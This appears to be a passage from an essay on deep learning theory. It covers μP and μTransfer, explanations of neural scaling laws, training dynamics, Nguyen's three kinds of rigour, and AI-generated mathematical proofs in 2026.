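A simple network shows why. It has one input, one output and n neurons between them, each with an input weight and an output weight, and it only multiplies and adds. Its output is the sum of n products, one for each neuron. The weights start out random, so some products are positive and others negative, and they mostly cancel. In the first training step, each output weight moves by a multiple of the matching input weight. This adds a multiple of the sum of the n squared input weights to the output, and these squares can't cancel because they are all positive. Their sum is about a hundred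 times larger with 10,000 neurons than with 100, so a step size that works for the narrow network is far too large for the wide one.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem, because only some layers have it. In a Transformer, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input would then change too little for the model to learn them. Yang and colleagues instead use the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which adjusts each layer separately so that a training step has about the same effect at any width. With Adam, a common training method, a developer who makes a network 16 times wider divides the learning rate by 16 in the middle and output layers and leaves it unchanged in the input layer. μP also gives the output layer smaller starting weights.

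Once a network follows this scheme, developers can find good settings on a small version and copy them to a large one, a procedure Yang and colleagues named μTransfer. They used it on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with about 13 million parameters, and each trial took about 1/220 as much computation as training BERT-large, so the whole search took roughly as much as one full training run instead of 256. With the copied settings, BERT-large had a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. When they copied settings without μP, training failed.

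A search on a model 168 times smaller found the settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using 7% as much compute as the final training run. With those settings, the larger model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and roughly matched a published model twice its size. The paper acknowledges that the rerun used the wrong form of attention by mistake, and that the new model needed more precise arithmetic because numerical errors kept disrupting its training. The better settings may therefore not account for the whole gain, but these flaws don't affect how little compute the search used.

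The theory behind μTransfer is incomplete. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data don't carry over from a small model to a large one, and copying settings between networks of different depths has support from experiments but not from theory. The method also requires a small model that is large enough for its best settings to match the large model's, but that still performs much worse, since otherwise there would be no need to train the large one. Yang and colleagues found that such sizes exist but couldn't explain why.

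μTransfer is good evidence that mathematics can improve AI, but what it improved was scaling. It made large training runs cheaper to prepare and more likely to succeed. Nor does it build in any knowledge of language or images, so it isn't the kind of human contribution that Sutton warned against.

### Why loss might follow a power law

μTransfer doesn't predict how well the large model will perform, but scaling laws provide an estimate. Deriving their fitted exponents mathematically could show when that estimate should stop holding.

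*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) begins with the number of ways in which data can vary. Photographs of a spinning globe may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, one number is enough to specify each photograph, so the collection has one dimension. Real collections have more dimensions, though usually far fewer than the number of pixels.

Suppose a model has to predict some smooth quantity in a space of d dimensions after seeing D examples. The distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the model in effect draws straight lines between the examples, its error grows as the square of that distance. The loss is the square of the error, so it grows as the fourth power:

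L ∝ D^(−4/d)

In four dimensions, doubling the data halves the loss, while in 40 dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. The same reasoning applies to parameters, because a model with more parameters can divide the space into smaller regions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had already derived an exponent of about 4/d for parameters.

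To test the prediction, Bahri and colleagues used networks with random parameters to generate data of a known dimension d, then trained other networks to imitate them. The measured exponents followed 4/d. They describe the relationship as "less clear" on standard image collections. Another experiment supported the theory better. The exponents changed when the researchers added noise to the images or switched to another collection, but not when they merged the categories into broader ones, as one would expect if the exponent depends on how the images vary and not on how people label them.

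The theory is difficult to test on text. If the data exponent is 4/d, where d is the dimension of the text, the value of 0.095 from Kaplan and colleagues implies 42 dimensions, the original Chinchilla value of 0.28 implies 14, and the value of 0.37 from Besiroglu and colleagues implies 11. These figures differ partly because Kaplan's law sets no floor on the loss. A proper test would require an agreed exponent and a separate measurement of d. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also describes it as unclear how such derivations carry over to large language models.

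Researchers can still use the theory to interpret their results. If a developer fixes the amount of data and keeps enlarging an already very wide network, the theory predicts an exponent of 1 for the remaining gain. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 1 for the size of its chemistry models and 0.54 for their data. It concludes that the models are already large enough and that better coverage of possible molecules would help more. Under the 4/d rule, an exponent of 0.54 corresponds to about seven dimensions, but this figure comes from the exponent, so it can't be evidence for the theory.

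Yizhou Liu and two co-authors proposed a different explanation in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They start from evidence that language models represent more features, such as topics or grammatical roles, than they have dimensions, so the features share dimensions and interfere with one another. If the features point in random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so a model twice as wide has half the interference. Liu and his co-authors predict that the loss above the floor will fall in the same proportion, almost regardless of how common each feature is.

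They confirmed this in a small artificial model and found a similar pattern in several families of public language models. If developers increase depth in proportion to width m, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the Chinchilla formula, for which Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34.

That agreement is impressive for a theory with so few assumptions, but it covers only model size, not how much data a model needs. The two explanations also predict different results when the data changes. If the dimension of the data sets the exponent for parameters, the loss should fall faster with model size on simpler data, whereas if interference sets it, the rate should hardly change. Training the same series of language models on several kinds of text could help decide between them. The interference theory also implies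 that its power law should end once a model is wide enough to give every feature its own dimension, which a fitted curve could not show.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious theory in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*. They treat a model as an infinite stack of blocks and prove that its output approaches a limit as blocks are added, if the later blocks don't magnify differences between their inputs and converge quickly to a fixed operation. Under further conditions, they derive power laws for parameters and data. They also conclude that models built like GPT-2 have "emergent intelligence", while models built like GPT-1 don't.

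The second conclusion depends on an odd definition of emergent intelligence, which Shu and colleagues equate with the behaviour of a model whose performance settles to a limit. But performance can settle at a poor level, as it does for a program that always gives the same useless answer. Their scaling laws are also upper bounds on the error, so the real error could fall faster. They derive an exponential law for training steps, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a power law to steps as well.

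### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that none of these theories can yet predict the exponents of realistic models before training. They nevertheless think that a theory is emerging and that it will resemble mechanics, the physics of forces and motion. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but they can relate its pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, a theory of learning might predict the loss and other overall measurements without explaining each parameter.

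One example concerns the curvature of the loss, which often looks like a valley near a minimum. With learning rate η and curvature s, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the curvature is 150, this factor is −0.5, so the parameters overshoot but end up closer. If the curvature is 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands farther away. The parameters get closer only when the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 at this learning rate.

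In experiments with several kinds of network, the curvature rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there, although one might expect training either to stay well below that boundary or to fail. Theorists later worked out why. As the parameters bounce from side to side, the changing shape of the valley pushes them towards a flatter part of it. This prediction is precise and holds for networks nobody can otherwise explain. But it applies to training in which each step uses the entire dataset, and theorists have not fully extended it to training on small batches, which is how developers train language models.

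Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that large models have only recently given theorists something to measure, and that other sciences took decades too. They also cite μP and scaling laws as partial theories that are already useful, in reply to those who think language models are too complicated. These replies make a theory seem possible, but they don't justify the confidence of their paper's title. Their comparisons with physics, like LeCun's with steam engines, are to cases where a theory did arrive.

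They list ten open problems that they expect the theory to be able to solve within the next decade, so their forecast can be checked. One problem is to predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data, the model's design and the training method. If theorists are still fitting those exponents to measurements in the mid-2030s, the forecast will have failed one of its clearest tests.

Even a completely successful theory might not establish that a network is safe to rely on. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, because worst-case theories have explained so little about real networks. That is a sensible way to build a science, but a hospital or an airline needs to know about rare failures. Simon and colleagues hope their theory will give safety research firmer foundations, for example by defining precisely what it means for a network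 to have learned a "feature". This would help people inspect a model, but they would need further work to bound how often it fails.

### Testing in place of understanding

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigour to describe what theory has and hasn't contributed. Conceptual rigour means clear terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour means results that researchers can reproduce, predict and explain. Operational rigour means the testing and engineering that make a system perform as intended. In Nguyen's account, deep learning has advanced mostly through operational rigour. Developers use test scores both to judge a system and to improve it, so they can make progress without knowing why a change works. Aircraft engineers also test heavily, but they can use a theory to work out what to expect.

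Testing a model can miss flaws that understanding it would reveal. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Such a classifier would score very well on a set of test photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a field.

Nguyen takes seriously the charge that deep learning is alchemy, but thinks incomplete understanding doesn't justify it, since doctors use many treatments they only partly understand. Nguyen sees two further problems in deep learning. A biologist can often tell whether a question concerns molecules, cells or whole organisms, but an AI researcher may not know whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, the training data or the training method. The features inside a network also seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. Research may reduce both problems, so they reflect the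 current state of the field more than a permanent difference from biology or medicine.

Nguyen's history of AI gives some reason to doubt that mathematics will supply what is missing. Early AI programs followed explicit rules that researchers could trace, but they broke down outside narrow tasks. The statistical methods that followed came with theorems about how well they would work on new data. Deep learning had weaker theoretical foundations than either, but it outperformed both. According to Nguyen, only a few theories of deep learning predict well beyond the conditions of the original experiments. The two Nguyen describes, scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks behind μP, both help developers to scale. Nguyen expects that new methods could change the balance again.

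Nguyen separates general intelligence from alignment, which means making systems act on the values of their designers or for the benefit of humanity. Operational rigour and more compute might be enough to produce general intelligence, because developers can measure and optimise what a system can do. Alignment also concerns what a system must never do, and Nguyen thinks test scores are not enough for that.

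Waymo's injury record shows that this isn't true of every safety problem, but crashes are common enough to count. Counting can't measure how often an AI system would help someone build a biological weapon, because even one success could be a disaster and the people attempting it would look for weaknesses that testers had missed. Nguyen's case for the value of a theory is much stronger there, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to having one.

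### Mathematics produced by scaled models

Large models began to produce mathematics while theorists were still trying to explain how the models work. When Williamson started preparing the congress lecture in May 2026, mathematicians still seemed to need persuading that language models could sometimes help with research. By July, AI systems had made progress on several well-known problems. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Another was the cycle double cover conjecture, about whether loops can cover a network so that every link belongs to exactly two of them.

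A larger claim followed on 8 September, when OpenAI released a manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning the solution breaks down after a finite time. OpenAI claims that this can happen when an external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem, allows a smooth external force in a proof of breakdown. A correct proof with such a force would therefore count, but it would leave open whether a flow can blow up without one.

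The evidence for these results is uneven. Nine mathematicians published remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and another mathematician wrote an exposition of OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. For the Navier–Stokes result, Williamson cites only the company's own manuscript. Even if that proof is correct, a prize is years away, because the Clay institute's rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

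Computers can check a proof quickly once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. Georges Gonthier completed such a check of the four-colour theorem in 2005, almost thirty years after the first proof, which had used a computer to work through a long list of cases. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, just as someone has to choose the right property when verifying a neural network. If nobody has formalised a result, expert readers have to check it. First Proof, a 2026 test that gives AI systems unpublished research problems, also relies on human referees, who grade each solution much as they would for a journal.

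A correct proof may not bring much understanding. Williamson describes a network of all the ways to arrange n objects, in which two arrangements are neighbours if swapping two objects turns one into the other. The problem was to find the largest hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, in this network. With four objects there are 24 arrangements, and 16 of them form a four-dimensional hypercube. For larger n, Williamson and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes variations on short programs and an automatic scorer selects the best.

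Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that seemed to produce large hypercubes for every n, but nobody knew why it worked. The mathematicians took several days to turn it into a construction they could explain. The dimension of its hypercubes grows as n log n, within a constant factor of the best possible. This resembles LeCun's account of engines, in which the working device came first and the explanation later. The explanation came within days because the program was short, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters.

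Williamson expects more proofs without understanding and wants mathematicians to change what they reward. The results of 2026 weaken the contrast between scale and mathematics, since large models trained with a lot of compute now produce mathematics. But when a model proves a theorem about fluids, the theorem doesn't explain why the model works or how often it will make mistakes on other problems.

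Some theorems would apply directly to AI. For example, a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would confirm some of the conjectured limits on a single pass through a Transformer, but developers would probably change little because chain of thought already gets around those limits. Theories of scaling and reliability still lack a workable mathematical description of natural data. Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems, and they expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI rather than from AI alone.
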